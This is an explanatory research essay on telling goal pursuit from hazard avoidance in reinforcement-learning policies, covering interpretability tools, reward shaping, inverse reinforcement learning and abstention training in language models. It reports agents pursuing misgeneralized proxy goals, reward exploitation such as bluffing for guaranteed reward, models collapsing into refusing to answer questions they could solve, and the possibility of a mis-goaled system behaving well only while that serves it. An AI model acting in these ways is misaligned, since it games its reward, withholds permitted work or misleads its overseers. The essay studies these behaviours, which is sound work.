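# Can interpretability tell hazard avoidance apart from goal pursuit in learned policies?

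## What is the difference between pursuing a goal and avoiding a hazard?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. When the scoring rule includes both gains and penalties, a program can score well by pursuing the gains, avoiding the penalties, or doing some of each, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Most such programs today are neural networks, and interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes internally to try to work out why it acts as it does.

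*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. A 14-by-14 grid holds an agent, five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple, gains nothing for picking up a shield, and loses a point whenever a monster touches it. The monsters chase the agent, and on each turn they have a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent cannot simply outrun them. When a monster touches an agent carrying a shield, the monster is destroyed and the shield is used up.

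An agent that scores well after training may have learned to go to apples. It may instead have learned mainly to keep away from monsters, eating whatever apples lie along the way. It may have learned to hoard shields, which keeps the penalties down (one agent in this game kept collecting them after the monsters were gone). Or it may have learned a route around the board that usually scores well.

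### The vocabulary

The agent is whatever chooses the moves. A state is the whole situation at one moment, an action is one move, and an episode is one full run of the game. Reward is the number that the scoring rule returns after an action, and a penalty is a negative reward. Most training methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. Training then adjusts the agent to increase the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used a γ of 0.999 for the platform game CoinRun, so the reward for a coin 700 steps away counts for about half its full value.

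The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each available action. Many systems train a critic, or value function, alongside it to estimate how much discounted reward will follow from the present state. Such a pair is called an actor-critic system, and the policy is the actor. In the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues, the actor and critic share every layer except the last, where one output gives the value estimate and nine give the preferences among actions. The numbers computed in the layers between input and output are the network's activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

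A hazard is a state that training penalised, or one that ended the episode and so cut off later reward. CoinRun has only the second kind. Its single reward is for the coin at the end of the level, so an agent that hits a buzzsaw gets no penalty but loses the chance to reach the coin. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. For example, a board with no monsters left is a distribution shift for an agent whose training games nearly always had some.

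### What reward does to a network

Most of these agents are trained with policy-gradient methods. The agent plays, and the training procedure compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's prediction. It then changes the weights so that actions with better results than predicted become more likely in similar states, and actions with worse results become less likely. After training, the policy computes its actions from the observation, which in most games does not include the reward.

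Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained policy need not contain any representation of reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as reaching the goal. Certain classical algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, but Turner replies that these proofs assume an agent that tries everything, which no real-world agent could survive. The essay covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a learned model of the environment, and Turner grants that some agents might come to seek reward for its own sake.

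One can accept that essay's distinction between what an agent was rewarded for and what it pursues without accepting its bolder predictions. Anyone can read the scoring rule to see what the agent was rewarded for, but what it pursues depends on the trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. The sign of the reward also doesn't establish whether the agent is pursuing a goal or avoiding a hazard, since a designer can often recast a penalty as a missed gain without changing which policy scores best.

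### Two motives, defined by what changes the actions

A policy shows goal pursuit if its actions depend on where the intended goal is, so that they change when someone moves or removes the goal. It shows hazard avoidance if its actions depend in the same way on where the hazards are. These definitions can be tested, whereas saying that an agent "wants" apples or "fears" monsters doesn't provide a test. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*, and let *s*′ be the same state with one apple moved. If π(*a*|*s*) and π(*a*|*s*′) differ over many such pairs, in a way that tracks the apple's position, the policy pursues apples. The test for avoidance is the same, except that a monster is moved instead of an apple.

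CoinRun provides an example of each test. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so its actions cannot have depended much on seeing the coin. It had learned to run to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible for their own CoinRun agent, and the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 32.2%, so that agent's actions did depend on seeing the hazard. The two results come from different networks, so they don't show that a single agent dodges hazards and ignores coins.

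The two dependences are separate, so a policy can have both in any proportion, or have neither and follow a fixed habit, such as always pressing "right". The proportions may also vary between situations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that heads for a piece of cheese in some mazes and, in others, for the corner where the cheese was during training. Shields are harder to classify, because an agent that walks towards one may be doing so to avoid monsters. We can test this by removing the monsters and watching whether the agent stops approaching the shield.

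Some writers require more than dependence before they call something a goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the phrase "planning towards internally-represented goals" only for a policy that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcomes. A reflex that turns the agent towards the nearest apple would not meet this stricter test, although it would pass the dependence test. They consider it an open question how far policies trained without an explicit model of the environment plan in this sense, which is a good reason not to make planning part of the definition.

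Even if moving an apple is enough to tell goal pursuit from hazard avoidance, examining the network is still useful, partly because the test covers only the states someone thought to try, and the worrying states are outside that set. Many systems, such as a language model trained on approval and disapproval, also have no apple or monster that an experimenter could move.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a quantity, such as the monster's column, from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many states, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of them to the known answer. If the sum predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the usual controls, which include probing a network with random weights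 (these probes do better than one might expect) and training the probe on scrambled labels to see how much it memorises. None of these controls can show that the network uses the information. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted two linear probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, one by ordinary least squares and one with a penalty on large weights. The unpenalised probe fitted the data better, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25. But when they took one person's activations and swapped in another person's value along that probe's direction, the model's answer came no closer to the other person's decade than with no swap. The same swap along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error. This happened because ordinary least squares weights each independent direction of variation by its covariance with the target divided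 by its variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a tiny correlation.

Attribution divides one of the network's outputs among parts of the input or among internal features. Hilton and colleagues used a version called integrated gradients, which scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one moves the output along the way. The shares sum to the total change in the output. When applied to the critic, the method usually gives coins a positive share ("good news") and enemies a negative one ("bad news"), though some signs come out wrong. Their best guess is that correlated features cause these errors. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, the network can add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimate is much the same either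 way, but the second method gives a harmless wall a negative share. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested a related method, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect an output. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map seemed to highlight enemies close to the player, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby danger. But when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther, the saliency barely changed. The map was therefore a poor guide to whether the agent ignored its enemies. The researchers also found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps, and only three were supported by any further experiment.

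Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or editing them by hand, to see how the output changes. Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and their agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. Unlike a probe, this kind of experiment shows that a change at this point in the network changes the actions. It is less certain whether the network ordinarily uses that point to choose its actions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives several possible reasons steering fails: the change may take activations outside the range that later layers received in training, it may also alter unrelated features, and a strength that suits one input may be wrong for another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies a sensible check, which is to make the change no larger than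 the differences in the network's own activations between natural inputs.

Activation resampling, also called activation patching or causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), replaces some activations with those that the network produced on another input. The network computed each replacement value itself, so unnatural activations are less of a concern, and the choice of the other input determines what the experiment tests. Mini and colleagues had found eleven channels (grids of activations) that seemed to track the cheese. When they filled these with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's favoured action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With values from a different maze that had its cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's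 position, so they carry mostly that and a little more. Resampling can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing part of the activations changed behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that did not carry the feature in question.

### Representing, evaluating and acting

Interpretability tools can produce three different findings about an agent near hazards, and people often report one as though it were another. If a monster is two squares to the agent's left, the network may represent the monster, meaning that a probe can recover its position. The network may also evaluate the monster as bad, meaning that the critic's estimate drops because the monster is there. And it may act because of the monster, meaning that changing the information about the monster's position changes the move.

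A network can represent something without acting on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines an image network that counts objects and collects its answer at one summary position. Halfway through the network, a probe could read the count from that position more than 90% of the time, but swapping in the position's activations from another image changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, swapping activations at the objects' own positions could change the answer, even though probes recovered the count poorly there. A probe's failure to find the monster is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores it.

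A hazard can also affect the critic's value estimate without affecting the agent's actions, or the reverse, because a standard actor-critic system uses the critic to help train the policy, not to choose moves. If a monster has cornered the agent, the value estimate should fall even though no move would help, and the policy may do what it would have done anyway. Conversely, a skilled agent avoids most hazards so reliably that meeting one hardly lowers its expected reward, so an accurate critic barely responds to the hazard even when it determines every move.

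*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule, drawn from the study of causation, that evidence of association does not justify a claim about what an intervention would do. "This agent avoids monsters" is a claim about what an intervention would do. Neither a probe nor a map of what the critic evaluates negatively can establish it, but resampling the monster's position and observing the agent's moves could.

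An agent may avoid a hazard only because it stands between the agent and the goal. Testing this requires removing the goal and checking whether the agent still avoids the hazard. In Shah and colleagues' invisible-coin test, the agent evidently did, because it kept finishing levels at about the same rate. However, it may have avoided hazards only because they blocked its habitual route to the right-hand end of the level.

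## Can behaviour during training tell the two apart?

Behaviour during training often does not distinguish the two. A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to a reward function, implies that a reward function that only gives a prize can have the same optimal policy as one that only imposes penalties. When it does, watching a well-trained agent in its training environment gives no clue to which reward function trained it, however long one watches.

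### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add small extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to stumble on its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which of these hints are safe. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

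R′ = R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), with Φ = 0 at every state that ends the episode.

This is potential-based shaping, and the same policies are best under R and R′. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. Any other change may lead the agent to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem holds because the hints cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds them up over an episode from state *s*₀ to state *s*_N. The shaped total equals the original total plus γ^*N* Φ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀), since every potential in between is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The agent can't change Φ(*s*₀), but its actions affect the final term by determining where the episode ends, so the potential has to be zero there. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and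 a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stands next to both on a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so it takes the exit with no original reward.

Because the final potential is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The value of each state therefore becomes V′(*s*) = V(*s*) − Φ(*s*) under any policy.

Hints that lack this balance can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the hints had been based on a potential, with no discounting, a full lap would have earned nothing.

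### A corridor with a prize, or with costs

In one example, an agent moves one square at a time, left or right, along a corridor of five squares numbered 0 to 4. It starts on one of the three middle squares, and the episode ends when it enters square 0 or square 4. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Under scheme G, the agent receives a reward of +1 for entering square 4 and 0 for every other move.

In scheme H, squares 1, 2 and 3 have a potential of 1. The reward for an ordinary step is then 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Entering square 0 gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and entering square 4 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The scheme has no positive rewards, only a small penalty for each ordinary step and a large one for entering square 0.

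The best policy under both schemes is to go right from every square. Squares 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under G, and −0.19, −0.1 and 0 under H. An accurate critic's estimates would therefore all be positive under G and zero or negative under H, even though the two actors would make the same moves.

Klassen points out that a designer can even make every shaped value zero, by setting Φ equal to the best policy's own value function. In the corridor, the shaped reward is then 0 for moves to the right, and for moves to the left it is −0.81 from square 1, −0.171 from square 2 and −0.19 from square 3. An accurate critic would output zero both next to the prize and next to the hazard.

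Watching the agent during training may not help either. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably throughout training.

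Changing the corridor does separate the schemes. One change is to replace the hazard on square 0 with a harmless exit that gives zero reward. Another is to keep the hazard but remove the prize. The table shows the best total an agent on square 1 can get by leaving through square 0 at once or by walking right to square 4.

| Corridor | G: left | G: right | H: left | H: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
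| As in training | 0 | 0.81 | −1 | −0.19 |
| Square 0 made harmless | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Prize taken from square 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |

When square 0 becomes harmless, an agent optimal for G still goes right. An agent optimal for H leaves at once by square 0, because 0 is better than −0.19. When the prize disappears, neither direction is better for the G agent, and the H agent goes right as before.

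So the sign of the value is no better a guide to motive than the sign of the reward. Goal pursuit and hazard avoidance differ only in whether the agent's behaviour depends on the prize or on the hazard. But the table describes agents that work out the best action afresh in each corridor, and a trained network may not. If it has only learned to press "right", it will go right in all three corridors, whichever scheme it was trained under.

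The corridor is not an unusual case. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid that contains a goal and a patch of lava. They found 5,000 with the same best policy, although agents learned it at very different speeds.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity it faces into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability means that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, so that they are really one set of incentives written in two ways. Experimental unidentifiability means that the observed behaviour is optimal under both functions, but some other environment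 would separate them. (They also count the constant reward function as representational. It makes every behaviour optimal, so no experiment can ever rule it out.)

The corridor contains both kinds of ambiguity. Changing the prize from 1 to 2 makes only a representational difference. The difference between G and H is also representational if an experimenter changes only the moves, for instance by making the floor slippery or adding a trapdoor from square 2 to square 0. The shaping formula covers the new moves too, so G and H still have the same best policies. (Amin and Singh's definition is stricter. It attaches rewards to single states and requires agreement at every discount factor, so only rescaling and constant shifts count as representational.) The ambiguity is experimental if the −1 belongs to a hazard that happened to be on square 0 throughout training, because a single corridor without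 the hazard is then enough to resolve it.

Adding a constant *c* to every reward in a task that never ends adds *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Amin and Singh's proof that constants are harmless assumes such a task. If an episode ends after *N* steps, the constant adds *c*(1 − γ^*N*)/(1 − γ), which depends on how long the agent stays, so a positive constant gives it an incentive to stay and a negative one an incentive to leave.

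If we add 0.2 to every reward in scheme G, for example, an agent on square 3 gets 1.2 by taking the prize now but 0.2/0.1 = 2 by pacing between the middle squares forever, so it avoids the prize square. If we subtract 0.5 from every reward instead, an agent on square 1 gets −0.545 by walking to the prize and −0.5 by leaving through square 0, so it leaves. Scheme H also penalises every step, but it preserves the best policy because it subtracts an extra 1 at both exits. This equals the total penalty for walking forever at 0.1 a step (0.1/0.1 = 1), so the penalties favour neither staying nor leaving.

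More experiments will resolve experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may be rewarded only at *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* on the way. Adding walls shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. An experimenter who could change the environment at will would need few trials. They would first let the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. They would then offer it a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over those two, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

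Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 grids in which the experimenter could change only the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing several mazes is the obvious remedy, but the theory assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each new maze, so a neural network that got lost in an unfamiliar one would appear to have odd preferences.

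### What unlimited data would leave open

A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. If an agent only ever takes optimal actions, its behaviour reveals almost nothing about the reward in states it never visits, except that the reward is too low to make entering them optimal. In scheme G, an agent that starts on square 1 would walk to the right whether entering square 0 brought a fine of a million or a prize of 0.8, so even perfect behaviour doesn't show whether square 0 is a deadly hazard or a slightly smaller prize.

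Mistakes carry more information. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*A*), where *A* is how much worse the action is than the best one (zero for the best, negative for the rest) and a higher β makes mistakes rarer. The agent will enter square 0 by mistake more often if the stakes there are low, so the frequency of these mistakes shows how large the stakes are, but not whether the reward is positive or negative. Going left from square 1 is 0.81 worse than going right under both G and H, so with β = 5 both agents make that mistake about 1.7% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

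That further change matters for hazards. Suppose a jump lands in a pit half the time. A penalty of 1 for the pit and nothing for safe ground gives an average reward of −0.5, and so does a penalty of 1 for safe ground and nothing for the pit. No behaviour in that environment can distinguish the two reward functions. If the jump later always lands safely, the first gives no penalty and the second gives a penalty of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the average reward for an action can take any value and still fit the old data. The result doesn't apply if the designer rules out rewards that vary with the state the agent lands in.

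More recent papers add to these results without overturning them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same framework and points out that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory from finite grids to continuous states and actions, and finds that rewards are still identifiable only up to shaping and changes to the reward in states the agent never visits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that a better estimator can't resolve the ambiguity, because the data have the same distribution under both rewards.

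Using more environments helps, but the choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same kinds of square but different layouts. Every reward function that fits the behaviour taught in the first grid also fits the behaviour taught in the second, so a learner taught in the first gets a reward function that works in both. Some reward functions that fit the second grid's behaviour don't fit the first's, so a learner taught only in the second can fail in the first.

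### From trajectories to a posterior over objectives

Bayes' rule can be used to weigh candidate motives. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of any system that moves about. A device chooses its next action directly from what it observes, by a fixed rule. An agent, in the paper's narrower sense, acts to maximise some reward function, apart from occasional slips.

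To calculate how well the agent description fits, one takes a candidate reward function R and solves for the best action in every state. The probability of the observed trajectory τ follows by supposing that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then averaging over all values of ε. Call the result *p*(τ|R). Weighting each candidate by its prior probability η(R) and adding up gives

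*p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ|R) η(R).

A similar sum over devices gives *p*_dev(τ). If the two descriptions are equally likely before seeing τ, the posterior probability that the system is an agent is *p*_agt / (*p*_agt + *p*_dev). The posterior probability of each objective R is proportional to *p*(τ|R) η(R).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. They favoured the device description when the triangle ran in circles and when it followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that a rule of turning right at each wall describes the wall-following path more simply, though one may be tempted to say "it wants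 to avoid walls".

The calculation showed that a turning rule fits wall-following better than balloon-seeking does. This is not a finding against hazard avoidance, because the only candidate objectives were the four balloons. A test for avoidance would have to include staying away from walls as a candidate.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this calculation to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and *p*_agt exceeds *p*_dev on average for its trajectories there. If reward is low but *p*_dev is higher, the policy has lost its skills instead. The paper checks the definition on four types of scripted trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid, each starting from a random square. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

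| Trajectory | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps unless it meets one memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes a competent policy with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, as Langosco and colleagues intended. But they wrote the trajectories themselves to imitate each kind of policy, so the results in the table test the formula rather than any trained network.

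The top row also shows why behaviour in training isn't enough to tell the two apart. While the goal stays put, "go to the goal" and "go to this square" produce the same moves. They have the same likelihood and the same prior, so Bayes' rule leaves them at equal odds however many trajectories we observe. Similarly, in the corridor, three moves right from square 1 have a likelihood of (1 − ε)³ under both G and H, which averages to ¼. Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization, including in their CoinRun and maze experiments, to experimental unidentifiability.

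The method soon becomes intractable beyond small grids. With one reward function per square, the 20-by-20 grid has about 400 candidates, and a computer can solve for the best policy under each. A game that the agent sees as pixels allows vastly more reward functions, each of which must be solved separately, and nobody knows how to assign them sensible prior probabilities. Training a network on every candidate instead would account for the biases of real training methods, but each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

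### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have looked for a measure of goal-directedness that is easier to compute. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a random reward function and taking a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. The ratio depends only on the policy, so "always go right" would score the same in the corridor whether G or H had produced it.

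*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a proposed utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) predicts what the system does. Every policy perfectly maximises some utility function, namely one that rewards exactly what the policy does, so a measure that allowed any utility function could not separate goal-directed policies from others. This measure therefore lets utility depend only on variables other than the actions, such as the states reached. Its developers hope to use a neural network's hidden states as those variables, which would extend the measure beyond behaviour.

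A model that lacks the ability to reach a goal can also look as if it isn't pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares what a model achieves with what its capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than random choice, and a negative score means it does worse. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score highly by making the best use of its poor measurements.

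All three measure how strongly a system is directed at something, which can include avoiding a hazard. "Stay off square 0" is as legitimate a utility function as "reach square 4". A researcher can score both, but the scores will differ only if the observed behaviour includes cases where the best move differs between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves bounds on what anyone can infer about unobserved cases. One of its proofs constructs a model that matches every observed interaction but assigns extreme outcomes to unobserved situations.

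Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by probing internal states. They reasonably ask what counts as a goal. That question is a serious problem for a universal score of goal-directedness, but much less of one for the test of moving one particular object.

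In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of that narrower test by having the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written out as text grids. Swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, so its moves evidently followed the goal's position. They then added a key to a grid with no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Taken alone, those last two figures would look like nearly pure goal pursuit.

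When two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them held a key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, against 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues accept that experiments like Amin and Singh's could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything, maximises a utility function and generalises perfectly to every new environment. They doubt that language models meet those conditions. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal could behave well whenever that served its purposes, so they examined the model's activations as well as its moves.

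## How does the balance of reward and penalty shape what is learned?

Suppose a system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one, and scores 0 for saying "I don't know". If its chance of being right is *q*, answering scores *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. That is positive only when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a system that maximises its score should answer above this threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.9 for λ = 9.

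A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. The wrong answer is the hazard, and abstaining avoids it but gives up the prize. Raising the penalty relative to the prize changes the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping does not. The signs of the scores still don't matter, because adding λ to all three gives 1 + λ for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ for abstaining, which removes the penalty but keeps the same confidence threshold for answering.

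### Teaching language models to abstain

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized does little to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and the option to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

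Training with the penalty worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and varied λ.

| λ | Threshold | Abstention | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Near zero | About 15% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones | Under 2% |
| 10 | 0.91 | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones | Under 1% |
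| 20 | 0.95 | All puzzles | None |

The effect was milder when the larger Qwen3.5-4B was trained on competition mathematics. Increasing λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to 34%.

At λ = 20, the model collapsed into abstention even though a much better policy existed. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores zero. The λ = 10 model had nearly collapsed too. Around step 80 of training, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, and that rate took until step 300 to fall to 10%.

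*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(*v*), where *v* is a learned number and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The slope σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) multiplies any push that the reward gives *v*, and this slope is close to zero once the model hardly ever answers. A model that never answers gets no evidence that answering would have earned reward. Designers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same slope multiplies that pull, so it vanishes too.

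The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, and that different questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also reduce the tendency to answer easy ones. The logic puzzles meet the first condition, since the λ = 0 model would average −2.36 points per puzzle if each wrong answer lost 20 points. As the model collapses into not answering, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The proof covers simplified policies, and part of it does not apply to ordinary language models. But in a live test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, within ten training steps the penalty stopped the model from answering questions it could still solve.

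The λ that training applies may also differ from the one the designer sets. Many methods sample a group of *G* responses to each question, subtract the group's average score, and divide by its standard deviation. If one response answers and the rest abstain, its adjusted score is √(*G* − 1) when right and −√(*G* − 1) when wrong, whatever λ is. The effective penalty is then 1 and the threshold 0.5. With λ = 4.5, training would therefore encourage answers at any *q* from 0.5 to 0.82, where the designer's rule gives answering a negative expected score. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant that skips the division. Che and colleagues propose training the model to always answer and report its confidence, scoring the accuracy of that report, and applying the threshold only after training. This would also remove a limitation noted in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*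 (2026), that each λ fixes one threshold and changing it generally means retraining.

*TIAR* (2026) keeps λ at 1 and instead varies the reward for abstaining, from +1 when all the model's sampled attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. The break-even point is still 0.5, since abstaining gets a higher reward than answering below it and a lower one above it, but the difference between the two rewards grows.

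A model that abstains on every question does not show hazard avoidance as defined by what changes its actions, because replacing a hard question with an easy one changes the hazard but not the model's action. The models trained with λ between 1 and 10 do respond to the difference, so in this experiment the heaviest penalty produced the least sensitivity to the hazard.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar all-or-nothing switch in a small model trained on school mathematics. The model began with 70.1% of its answers right, which is the threshold for a λ of about 2.3. After training, it abstained on 1–3% of problems with a quarter of that penalty and on 99% or more with four times that penalty. The threshold at the higher penalty is 90%, and a model that is right 70% of the time overall is probably more than 90% reliable on some problems, so it probably withheld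 answers that were worth giving.

The main experiments used logic problems in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from some rules. The model always earned at least a fixed reward *b* for claiming that the statement followed, even without a proof. It earned *r* for claiming that the statement did not follow, but only if a checker accepted the supporting work. When the statement did not follow, the model could bluff for a guaranteed *b* or attempt an honest answer, which earned *r* with probability *p*. The two options have equal expected reward when *pr*/*b* = 1.

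Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave *r* at random with the starting model's probability *p*, so both had the same expected payoff at first. They set *pr*/*b* to 0.95, slightly in favour of bluffing. All four runs under the checker slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Only the checker gave more reward as the model's supporting work improved. The initial balance of payoffs therefore did not alone determine what the model learned.

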